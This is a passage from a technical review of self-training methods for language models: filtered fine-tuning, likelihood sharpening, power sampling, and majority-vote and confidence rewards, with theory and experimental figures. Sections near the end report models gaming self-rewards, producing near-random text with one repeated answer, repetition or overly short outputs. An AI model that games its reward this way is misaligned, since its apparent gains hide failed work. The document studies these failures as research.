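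| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Expert iteration improved the success rate on a single attempt and the best-of-32 success rate in every round. Reinforcement learning did far better on a single attempt, but its best-of-32 rate barely changed on miniF2F and fell below its starting point on PutnamBench. By the latter measure, imitating filtered outputs preserved useful variety better than optimizing the reward directly.

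The comparison doesn't equalize the amount of training, and it measures how much shorter a proof becomes, not how many problems the model solves. The models' starting points may also explain why filtered fine-tuning helped at 32 attempts here but hurt at 64 in Strozzi's experiment. The ProofOptimizer model was new to its task, so the early rounds could teach it what to do. Strozzi's model could already do its task, so further training had less to add and concentration could do more harm.

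### Evidence of wider reach

The best-documented gains at large k come from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic, tables and predicting what programs do. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on it.

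On AIME 2024, the smaller base model overtook its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The larger base model did not overtake its trained version within the range tested. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out from clues who owns what and lives where, both trained models exceeded what their base models reached. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pre-training, where models see a lot of mathematics but probably few such puzzles.

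In a second experiment that fits this explanation, models trained on 3,000 problems from a single field were tested on all six fields. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when the training problems came from other fields, perhaps because training in any field brought out abilities the models already had. Scores in logic, tables and program prediction improved little unless the training problems came from the same field. Part of the same-field improvement could come from learning how to present an answer, which would raise pass@k at every k without improving the models' reasoning.

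The length of training also affects the result. Cheng and colleagues measured pass@k at several points while training the smaller model. Until about step 160, the end of the first pass over the data, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. Entropy also fell rapidly until step 160, then levelled off. An evaluation at step 160 would have shown only narrowing. The later rise in pass@k doesn't by itself show that the model has passed its base, because it starts from a reduced level.

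ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) goes further in this direction, with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. It used a KL penalty but periodically reset the penalty's reference model, which lets the trained model keep moving away from its starting point. In Strozzi's summary, this training raised pass@k at every k. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, and it could colour larger graphs than any in its training data.

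Strozzi questions whether a score of zero shows that a problem was beyond the model's ability. In the program-writing experiment, the model solved none of the three to five examples of some task types, but it solved 5% to 38% when tested on more examples. The objection is sound for small samples, but weaker against a rise at every k or success on problems larger than those in training. ProRL is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves in practice than that it creates entirely new abilities.

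There is no comparable result here for filtered fine-tuning on a task the model already knows. Strozzi suggests this may be because the training was short, the starting model was fixed and nothing rewarded exploration.

### How easy problems open up hard ones

A self-training loop can solve problems that its base model practically never solved, even though selection adds no new outputs for any individual problem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easy problems can improve its chances on hard ones.

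Suppose a hard problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in 0.001% of attempts, and even 1,024 attempts would produce a correct solution only 1% of the time. Problems that need just one of these steps are solved in one attempt out of ten. If training on those solutions raises the success rate per step to 50%, the success rate on the five-step problem rises to 3%. A batch of 64 attempts then includes a correct solution 87% of the time, which the filter can add to the training data. At 90% per step, the model solves the hard problem in 59% of single attempts.

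Every solution in this example had some probability from the beginning, so enough samples from the base model would, in principle, have included it. But the loop reduced the number of attempts needed from about 100,000 to two. This is how repeated rounds differ from a single round of selection with more samples, and why models in the STaR experiments learned to add longer numbers after shorter ones.

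He and colleagues have direct evidence of this kind of transfer. They trained for one pass over the problems, so each problem was new to the model when it made its 32 attempts. The base model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 problems. The model in training solved 7,860 with standard GRPO and 8,065 with the best version, which combined the higher reward for unlikely proofs with extra training steps. Apart from some random variation, the additional solutions must come from what the model learned on other problems. The base model may still be able to find them with more attempts, especially since most problems in the training set had already been solved by an earlier, very compute-intensive search.

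Transfer requires problems of suitable difficulty at each stage. In the five-step example, a set of only five-step problems would leave the filter almost nothing to select, while a set of only one-step problems would soon yield only solutions the model could already produce. Easy problems are still worth keeping for other reasons. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier problems from a mathematics training set, the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

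## The model's own likelihood as the filter

Without an external check, a filter can still keep the outputs that the model itself considers most probable. Huang and colleagues developed a theory of such loops. Their self-reward is the log-probability of a whole output,

r_self(x, y) = ln p_0(y | x),

which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Such a filter can only bring out what the model already holds. Huang and colleagues argue that this is difficult for computational reasons: scoring an output is easy, but finding the output with the best score is hard.

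### Why the likeliest output is hard to find

The model can score an output in one pass, but finding the highest-scoring output means searching all possible outputs, whose number grows exponentially with length. This search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

Greedy decoding takes less compute than an exact search for the model's most likely output, but it can miss that output. Suppose a model begins its output with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. Only one continuation can follow A, while three equally likely continuations can follow B. Greedy decoding picks B and produces an output with a probability of 20%, although the output that begins with A has a probability of 40%.

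Greedy decoding always finds an output whose probability is above 1/2, because each of its tokens is more likely than all the alternatives at that step combined. A self-training loop therefore only needs to raise the most likely output's probability above 1/2, not all the way to 1, to guarantee that greedy decoding returns it.

### Sharpening and coverage

Huang and colleagues call a trained model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most probable output a probability of at least 1 − δ. If several outputs tie for most probable, their combined probability must be at least 1 − δ. For example, a (0.05, 0.1)-sharpened model produces the base model's most probable output at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require that output to be correct, so a perfectly sharpened model can be wrong on every question.

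The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the base model already produces its mode, y*(x). Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = E_x[1 / p_0(y*(x) | x)],

which is the average number of draws needed to see the mode once. A large C means poor coverage. In the example with ten questions and three answers each, the mode always has probability 0.5, so C is 2.

For long outputs, C can be extremely large. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the mode for 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the likelier result of every flip. But the probability of that sequence is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so the coin will practically never produce it, and C is about 1.5 × 10²². Nearly all the sequences the coin does produce have between 45 and 75 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than all heads, but there are more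 than 10²⁸ such sequences.

### How many samples fine-tuning needs

In the fine-tuning version of the method, the base model writes N outputs for each of n prompts. The filter keeps the most probable output for each prompt, and a new model trains on these by log-loss. Apart from constants and a term for the confidence level, Huang and colleagues prove that this produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model if the total number of samples is about

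n · N ≈ C · ln|Π| · ln(1/δ) / (δε²),

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. They assume that one of these models reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs exactly.

The formula combines the number of outputs needed per prompt with the number of prompts needed. Because C is an average, the mode can have probability below ε/C on at most a fraction ε of prompts. Drawing about (C/ε) · ln(1/δ) outputs per prompt therefore finds the mode on nearly all the others. Teaching the new model to give the mode on prompts it hasn't seen takes about ln|Π|/(δε) training prompts.

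No method of this kind can do much better in general. Huang and colleagues prove that for some sets of models, any algorithm that only draws outputs from the base model and reads their probabilities needs at least C · ln|Π|/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to raise the mode's probability above 1/2. An algorithm that draws more outputs for some prompts than for others can reduce the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε, but it still can't select a mode that never appears among its samples.

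They suggest that C may be small in practice, because several studies have found that language models usually produce a desirable answer within a modest number of attempts. In their own tests, nearly every model gave at least one correct answer in 50 attempts on most problems. But these results count correct answers in any wording, while C concerns one exact text. Some of the tasks also had only two or four possible answers, so guessing would often succeed.

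### Exploring beyond the base model's samples

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can optimize the same self-reward. If training uses only pairs of outputs from the base model, it still depends on coverage. It also needs the mode to be clearly more probable than the next most probable output, because outputs with nearly equal probability receive nearly equal rewards. Fine-tuning on the best of N doesn't need this gap, because it selects the most probable sample however small the difference.

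Reinforcement learning has the advantage of drawing new outputs from the model as it changes. Huang and colleagues analyse an algorithm called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar outputs. The number of samples it needs depends on how well the model can generalize from outputs it has tried to those it has not, rather than on C. For models that score each output by a weighted sum of d known features, this number grows only polynomially with d, while fine-tuning on base-model samples can need exponentially many.

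The coin shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has one parameter, the chance of heads, and uses it for every flip. In each round, the model generates sequences in batches of 50, the filter keeps the most probable sequence in each batch, and the model's chance of heads becomes the average share of heads in the kept sequences. These contain about 71 heads on average in the first round, then 81, 89, 96 and 99. After five rounds, the loop has almost reached the all-heads sequence, which the base model would practically never have generated.

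This loop has no exploration bonus, so repetition alone can supply some of the benefit. Repetition helps because each kept sequence gives the model information about every flip. A lookup table with a separate entry for each sequence could not generalize this way. Huang and colleagues note that their example is highly simplified, since anyone who knew the feature weights could sharpen the model by multiplying them by a constant.

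### Experiments with likelihood selection

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 series, on mathematics, logic and science questions. For each question, they drew 50 outputs at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest log-probability. For every combination of model and task, this was more accurate than drawing a single output. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, though not in every combination. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

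Selection sometimes reduced accuracy as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities were only weakly related to correctness. Another was a bias toward short answers, because every additional token lowers an output's total probability. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 200-token worked solution has a probability of less than one in a billion. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the filter picked short answers that left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens generally gave larger gains, as did majority voting.

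They then trained two models on the selected outputs for the most promising tasks. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% on the logic test ProntoQA, and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, but with an uncertainty of nearly 6 points. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint during training, so the gains are probably larger than a developer could expect in practice. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn to produce in one attempt some of the answers it previously needed 50 attempts and a filter to find.

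### The power distribution

A loop can adjust the probability of every output according to its log-probability, instead of selecting one output. Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this adjustment connects three methods that look different.

As with soft selection by a score, the best distribution for a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to p_0 · exp(r/β). If the reward is ln p_0, then exp(r/β) is p_0 raised to the power 1/β, and the optimum is

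p_α(y | x) ∝ p_0(y | x)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β.

This is the power distribution, p_α. A penalty weight of 1 squares every output's probability before rescaling, and a weight of 1/3 raises it to the fourth power. A weaker penalty gives a higher exponent, and as the penalty approaches zero, only the most likely output remains. A model can also reach this distribution by training on samples from p_α with ordinary log-loss, a method that Tomihari and Sato call power self-distillation.

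Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, had already proposed sampling from the power distribution without training, and proved that this differs from lowering the temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens whole outputs. In the example with A and B, an exponent of 2 gives the output that begins with A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. The three outputs that begin with B have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start, at 57%. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights for the first token are instead 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, which reduces A's probability to 31%.

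Tomihari and Sato give the exact difference for any two tokens. If p(a) is the probability of token a, and q_a(z) is the probability of each continuation z after it, the two methods give that token weights of

p(a)^α for temperature 1/α, and p(a)^α · Σ_z q_a(z)^α for the power distribution.

When α is a whole number, the extra sum is the chance that α independently drawn continuations are all identical. The power distribution therefore favours tokens after which the model has few plausible ways to continue. A sampler that uses only next-token probabilities can't calculate this sum.

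If each round trains on low-temperature samples and fits them exactly, then over repeated rounds the model converges to the greedy decoding output, which begins with B in this example. Selecting by the probability of the whole output instead makes it converge to the most probable output, which begins with A.

Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts with a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the relative probabilities of the two texts, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one. After enough of these steps, the texts follow the power distribution. Karan and Du build the output in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewriting steps per block. On MATH500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH test set, this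 takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Later samplers need less compute. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the base model mainly there.

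### When higher likelihood means higher accuracy

Neither the power distribution nor the sharpening definition guarantees better answers. Tomihari and Sato derive the condition under which accuracy improves. Increasing α slightly changes the probability of each output at the rate

∂p_α(y)/∂α = p_α(y) · (ln p_0(y) − E_{p_α}[ln p_0]),

so outputs with an above-average log-probability gain and the others lose. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying by c(y) and adding over all outputs gives

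∂E_{p_α}[c]/∂α = Cov_{p_α}(c, ln p_0).

Accuracy therefore rises with α exactly when correctness and log-probability have a positive covariance. For a pass-or-fail measure, this means correct outputs have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones.

The covariance depends on α, so sharpening can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and thirty other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities raises accuracy from 30% to 36%, because the thirty unlikely answers almost disappear. Higher exponents mainly shift probability from the correct answer to the more likely wrong one, so accuracy falls to 24% at an exponent of 4 and 15% at 6.

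Huang and colleagues found that correct outputs tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every model and task they examined. But these comparisons pool all the problems in a dataset, so part of the difference may arise because outputs for easy problems are both more probable and more often correct. The identity requires a positive covariance within each problem, or at least on average across problems. The accuracy gains from choosing among 50 outputs for the same question are more direct evidence of this covariance.

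### Results on MATH500

Tomihari and Sato tested power sampling and power self-distillation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an exponent of 4. For distillation, they drew power samples for 500 other MATH problems and fine-tuned the model on those samples. Sampling took more than a day on one GPU, and fine-tuning took under an hour. The table also includes reinforcement learning on the self-reward. Log-probabilities are per-token averages under the corresponding base model.

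| Model | How it samples | Accuracy | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain | 50.8% | −0.316 |
| Base | Temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | −0.061 |
| Base | Power sampling | 71.4% | −0.077 |
| Power-distilled | Plain | 64.3% | −0.089 |
| Power-distilled | Temperature 0.25 | 72.2% | −0.043 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning on self-reward (β = 0.33) | Plain | 49.9% | −0.224 |

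One round of distillation kept about two thirds of the gain from power sampling, while using only as much compute per sample as ordinary sampling. But lowering the base model's temperature worked better than plain sampling from the distilled model, and achieved 85% of the gain from power sampling. In this test, sharpening whole outputs was therefore only slightly better than sharpening individual tokens. Low temperature also produced a higher average log-probability than power sampling but lower accuracy, so log-probability is only a rough guide to correctness.

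The three methods share an optimum in theory, but the last row shows that training may not reach it. With a penalty weight of β = 0.33, the optimum of reinforcement learning is the power distribution with an exponent of about 4, yet training barely changed accuracy. Two other penalty weights gave accuracies of 49.5% and 52.2%. Imitating power samples worked much better than optimizing the self-reward.

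The size of the gain also depends on the model. Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.9% on MATH500 with plain sampling, 51.3% with power sampling, and 47.0% after distillation. A randomly initialized model scored zero with or without power sampling, as the identity predicts, because its probabilities contain no information about mathematics.

Power sampling can score nearly as well as reinforcement learning with an answer key. Karan and Du report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 74.8% on MATH500 with power sampling and 78.5% after training with GRPO. On the coding test HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models tested, though the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. That training lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which makes power sampling look better by comparison.

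Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much larger gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning. Their baseline was ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. Power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. But replacing the base model's top token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the AIME gain from reinforcement learning. Here, reinforcement learning had changed some token choices in ways that sharpening the base model did not reproduce.

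### How the exponent grows over rounds

Tomihari and Sato ran a single round of distillation. If a loop repeats it and fits each target exactly, the result depends on which model supplies the scores. Suppose the frozen base model scores the outputs in every round. Each round then multiplies the current distribution by the same factor, p_0^(1/β), so the exponent increases by a fixed amount:

p_t ∝ p_{t−1} · p_0^(1/β), and so p_t ∝ p_0^(1 + t/β).

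If the current model supplies the scores, each round instead raises the current distribution to the power 1 + 1/β, and the exponents multiply:

p_t ∝ p_{t−1}^(1 + 1/β), and so p_t ∝ p_0^((1 + 1/β)^t).

With β = 1, five rounds give an exponent of 6 under frozen scores and 32 under current scores. A single round of KL-penalized self-reward would need penalty weights of 1/5 and 1/31, respectively, to reach the same distributions. The choice of scorer determines whether the exponent grows linearly or exponentially with the number of rounds.

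Small differences in probability between outputs grow quickly as the exponent increases. If one output starts out 10% more probable than another, it becomes 77% more probable at an exponent of 6 and 21 times as probable at an exponent of 32.

When the filter keeps the most probable of N outputs, it doesn't matter whether the frozen model or the current model scores them. Raising probabilities to a power preserves their order, so the same output is most probable under both models. Sampling from the current model still speeds up the concentration, because its candidates tend to be more probable to begin with.

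The next table applies different exponents to the ten-question example, with β = 1.

| Exponent | Rounds with frozen scores | Rounds with current scores | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 38% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 42% | 91% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 47% | 75% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 5 | between 2 and 3 | 49% | 62% | 0.21 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

At an exponent of 6, the model's single-attempt accuracy has nearly reached the 50% ceiling, but its pass@10 has fallen by more than a third. Accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. Where the first answer is right, it rises from 50% to 95%. Where the second is right, it falls from 30% to 4%, and where the third is right, from 20% to 0.4%. The covariance is negative on half of the questions, but the gains on the other half outweigh the losses.

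Karan and Du found no such loss on MATH500, where power sampling matched the base model's pass@k at the largest k they tested. This is probably because their sampler only approximates the power distribution. Each run starts from a new draft and takes few steps, so separate runs can end with different solutions. Zhang and colleagues saw a small loss with the same kind of sampler. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Repeated training on sharpened outputs would reduce the variation between runs, because each new draft would come from an already concentrated model.

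### Long texts and the most probable output

Sharpening can make a long text much less typical, even if it hardly changes any single token. The biased coin's flips are independent, so raising the probability of the whole sequence to a power is the same as lowering the temperature of each flip. The chance of heads rises from 60% to 84% at an exponent of 4 and to 92% at an exponent of 6. After five rounds with frozen scores, a typical sequence therefore has 92 heads, and only about one in 4,500 sequences is all heads. After five rounds with current scores, more than 99.9% of sequences are all heads.

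If each flip stood for a choice between two words, the original coin would give varied text, and the mode would give the more common word every time. Each choice would be reasonable by itself, but the proportions would be wrong for a writer who uses that word only 60% of the time. Log-loss on the original text would penalize the sharpened model for this error.

Tests on long mathematical solutions fit this concern. Zhang and colleagues found that on AIME, power sampling raised the share of outputs that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A phrase that has already occurred several times is often easy to predict, so repeating it again lowers the output's log-probability only slightly. The sampler's limited number of steps may also have contributed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the power distribution. On MATH500, where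 solutions are shorter, Karan and Du found that power sampling raised accuracy and slightly increased the average length, from 600 to 679 tokens.

Even a model that is nearly always right can have a wrong mode. Suppose it gives the correct answer 99% of the time, spread over 990,000 wordings with probability 0.000001 each, and gives one short wrong answer, always worded the same way, the remaining 1% of the time. The wrong answer is the mode because it is 10,000 times as probable as any single correct wording. A single round with β = 1 squares the probabilities, which would raise the wrong answer's share from 1% to 99%. Majority voting would keep the correct answer because it counts all wordings of the same answer together.

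## Majority votes and confidence as rewards

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used majority voting as a filter. A language model answered each question several times, then trained on the solutions that reached the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods typically stopped after one round.

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on the unlabelled test questions. At every training step, the model samples a new group of answers to a question, and each output that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues applied the same reward to ordinary training sets. Other methods reward certainty instead of agreement, for example by giving higher scores to outputs whose next-token distributions have low entropy.

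### The majority-vote update

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the majority-vote reward for one question at a time. Let m_t be the total probability of all outputs that end in the majority answer in round t. If a KL penalty of weight β holds the new model near the current one, the best update multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by e^(1/β) and rescales. This gives

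m_{t+1} = m_t · e^(1/β) / (m_t · e^(1/β) + 1 − m_t), and so m_{t+1}/(1 − m_{t+1}) = e^(1/β) · m_t/(1 − m_t).

Each exact round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at probability 0.5 rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 in three rounds. As with a pass-or-fail filter, the outputs that reach this answer keep their relative odds from the base model. In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer but still varies its reasoning as the base model did.

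The KL penalty doesn't stop this process, because each round uses the current model as the reference. If the base model stayed the reference, the odds could rise by a factor of e^(1/β) only once, and the answer in the example would stay at 0.73. But even a fixed reference does little to limit the odds when the penalty is weak. Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of e^1000.

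He and colleagues state as a theorem that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority never changes and its probability rises at every step. A steady rise is not enough. A probability that starts at 0.5 and gains 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.7. The proof itself relies on a stronger condition, that every step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the exact update. If a step covers a fraction η, it multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − m, by

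1 − η · (α − 1)m / (1 + (α − 1)m), where α = e^(1/β).

This factor is less than 1 and gets smaller as m grows, so m does converge to 1. Two inequalities in the proof are reversed because it uses the factor for m near 1 from the start, when convergence is slower. Using the factor for the starting value of m instead fixes the proof.

The theorem also gives a rate of e^(−1/β), which holds only for full updates and only once m is close to 1. For partial updates that cover a fraction η of the distance, the rate approaches 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, each full update eventually leaves 37% of the remaining probability, while a partial update with η = 0.1 leaves 94%. At these rates, reducing the remaining probability tenfold takes 2.3 full updates or 35 partial ones.

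Plain gradient steps can be slower still. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a model that stores a separate score for each answer. As the majority answer nears certainty, each gradient step's changes to these scores shrink toward zero. The total probability of the other answers then falls roughly as one over the number of steps, which is slower than any geometric rate and violates the condition in the proof. Gradient steps also favour common reasoning paths over rare ones, as with the Lean proofs, so ordinary training need not preserve the base model's relative odds.

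The basic prediction held in a small test. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, using 1,024 samples for each majority vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

### When the majority changes

He and colleagues normally use only eight samples per vote, so an answer other than the model's most probable one can win by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these sampling errors from cases in which the most probable answer is itself wrong. Taking more samples per vote corrects only the sampling errors. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote among five samples picks the right answer 32% of the time, while a vote among 65 picks it only about 5% of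 the time.

During training, a chance win also affects later votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often the answer that starts as the second most likely ends up with all the probability. When the two leading answers start with similar probabilities, a few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. If each answer has its own score, the runner-up wins when normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap between the two scores. This noise is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter halves the noise. In simulations of one question with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

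In a network, the answers share weights, so lowering the scores of the trailing answers also changes those of the two leaders. It lowers the score of whichever leader is more closely tied to the trailing answers. A lower learning rate doesn't remove this bias.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three models from the Qwen and Llama families, using multiple-choice questions with ten options. Simulations based on measurements of each model before training predicted the winning letter better than a regression fitted to the results afterwards. When they trained a model on 64 questions together, the letter that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. These rates may not apply to long solutions, because every answer was a single letter and the experiment left out questions on which one letter already had at least 95%.

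### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples or the KL penalty mostly affected how soon accuracy fell. With the most stable settings they found, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

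They compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and found three patterns of failure.

| Reward | Score for an output | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over tokens to the model's next-token distribution | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of its token probabilities | Very short outputs |
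| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of its tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of its next-token distributions | Repetition |

The last three rewards fail in ways that follow from their formulas. The probability reward favors short outputs, as selection by total log-probability does. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length, but a model can raise the average by adding predictable text. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to −0.08. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would reduce the bias toward short outputs, but their results indicate that it can replace that bias with repetition.

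Training on majority votes can also collapse suddenly. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 samples per question. At its peak, the training roughly doubled the base model's average accuracy on three tests. It matched the best results from training on true labels when the problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions. When the model was trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped.

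After the collapse, the model responded to almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Its answers had concentrated even though the text before them had become more random. This earns the highest possible reward because all the samples for each question agree.

The theorem of He and colleagues doesn't predict this outcome. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every question, its final accuracy would equal that of the base model's majority votes. In the example with ten questions and three answers each, that is 50%, up from 38% for single samples. Accuracy can fall close to zero only if the majority answer changes on many questions, which the theorem assumes never happens.

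One remedy is to fix the labels, which makes that assumption partly true. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the base model once and trained against those labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with new votes at every step, and reached about the same accuracy. Training can still fail with fixed labels, however. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on one fixed batch of outputs and rewards, the majority-vote reward reached 1 but accuracy on the test problems fell to zero.

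Shafayat and colleagues tried two other remedies. Stopping early worked well, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and true answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to find that step. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse. They could select these problems without true answers by measuring how strongly the base model's samples agreed.

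### How questions affect one another

Training on a single question mostly strengthens the answer the model already prefers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The correctness of the model's greedy answer changed on only three problems, from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Yet training on a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model trained separately on six problems for which its highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Each time, its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These two problems were favourable choices, because they were the two whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly.

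A larger test used 32 DAPO problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Over 100 training steps, the majority vote never matched the true answer, but accuracy on two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, still rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for such transfer in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In the models they measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output at practical batch sizes, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. Wrong votes therefore do little harm if their errors push the weights in unrelated directions, because the sum of such errors in a batch of B questions grows as √B, while the useful signal eventually grows as B.

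One study compared the gradients from majority votes with those from true labels on five Qwen and Llama models. After correction for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but by a first-order estimate the update still improved expected accuracy on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels left the gradient's direction unchanged, but flipping the same number by a rule that favoured certain lengths changed it, because those errors all pushed the gradient the same way.

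This match between gradients helps explain the early gains, but it applies only to individual updates. Over a whole run, training with true labels still ended ahead. The match also doesn't fully explain the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, in which the model trained on the same few questions many times. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate in that situation.

The number of training problems strongly affects whether a model collapses. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Sets of up to 128 problems were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across all three random seeds. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a small set through local changes that leave its general behaviour intact. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.057, about half the value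 for 512 problems.

Shafayat and colleagues give a related explanation. On a small set of questions, the model's samples for each question soon all agree, so the votes are unanimous and training has nothing left to change. On a large set, training keeps reaching questions on which the samples disagree, and a simple way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every question.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical model. Suppose N questions each have two possible answers, and z_i is the log-odds of the first answer to question i. Part of the network is specific to each question, while another part shifts all the answers in the same direction. On average, training then changes the log-odds at a rate proportional to

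F(z_i)/N + λ² · (average of F over all questions),

where F is the push toward the current majority answer and λ is the strength of the shared part. With more questions, each receives a smaller share of the training specific to it, so it stays undecided for longer. The shared part learns from all of them and doesn't slow down.

If half of the questions favour one answer and half favour the other, their effects on the shared part initially cancel. But with three votes per question, a small imbalance grows as long as the probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79. If the questions take too long to leave this range, the imbalance pushes them all toward the same answer. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.62 for the preferred answers, this happened in half of the runs when there were about 536 questions. Doubling λ reduces that number of questions to roughly a quarter. When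 all the questions started outside the range, they never collapsed.

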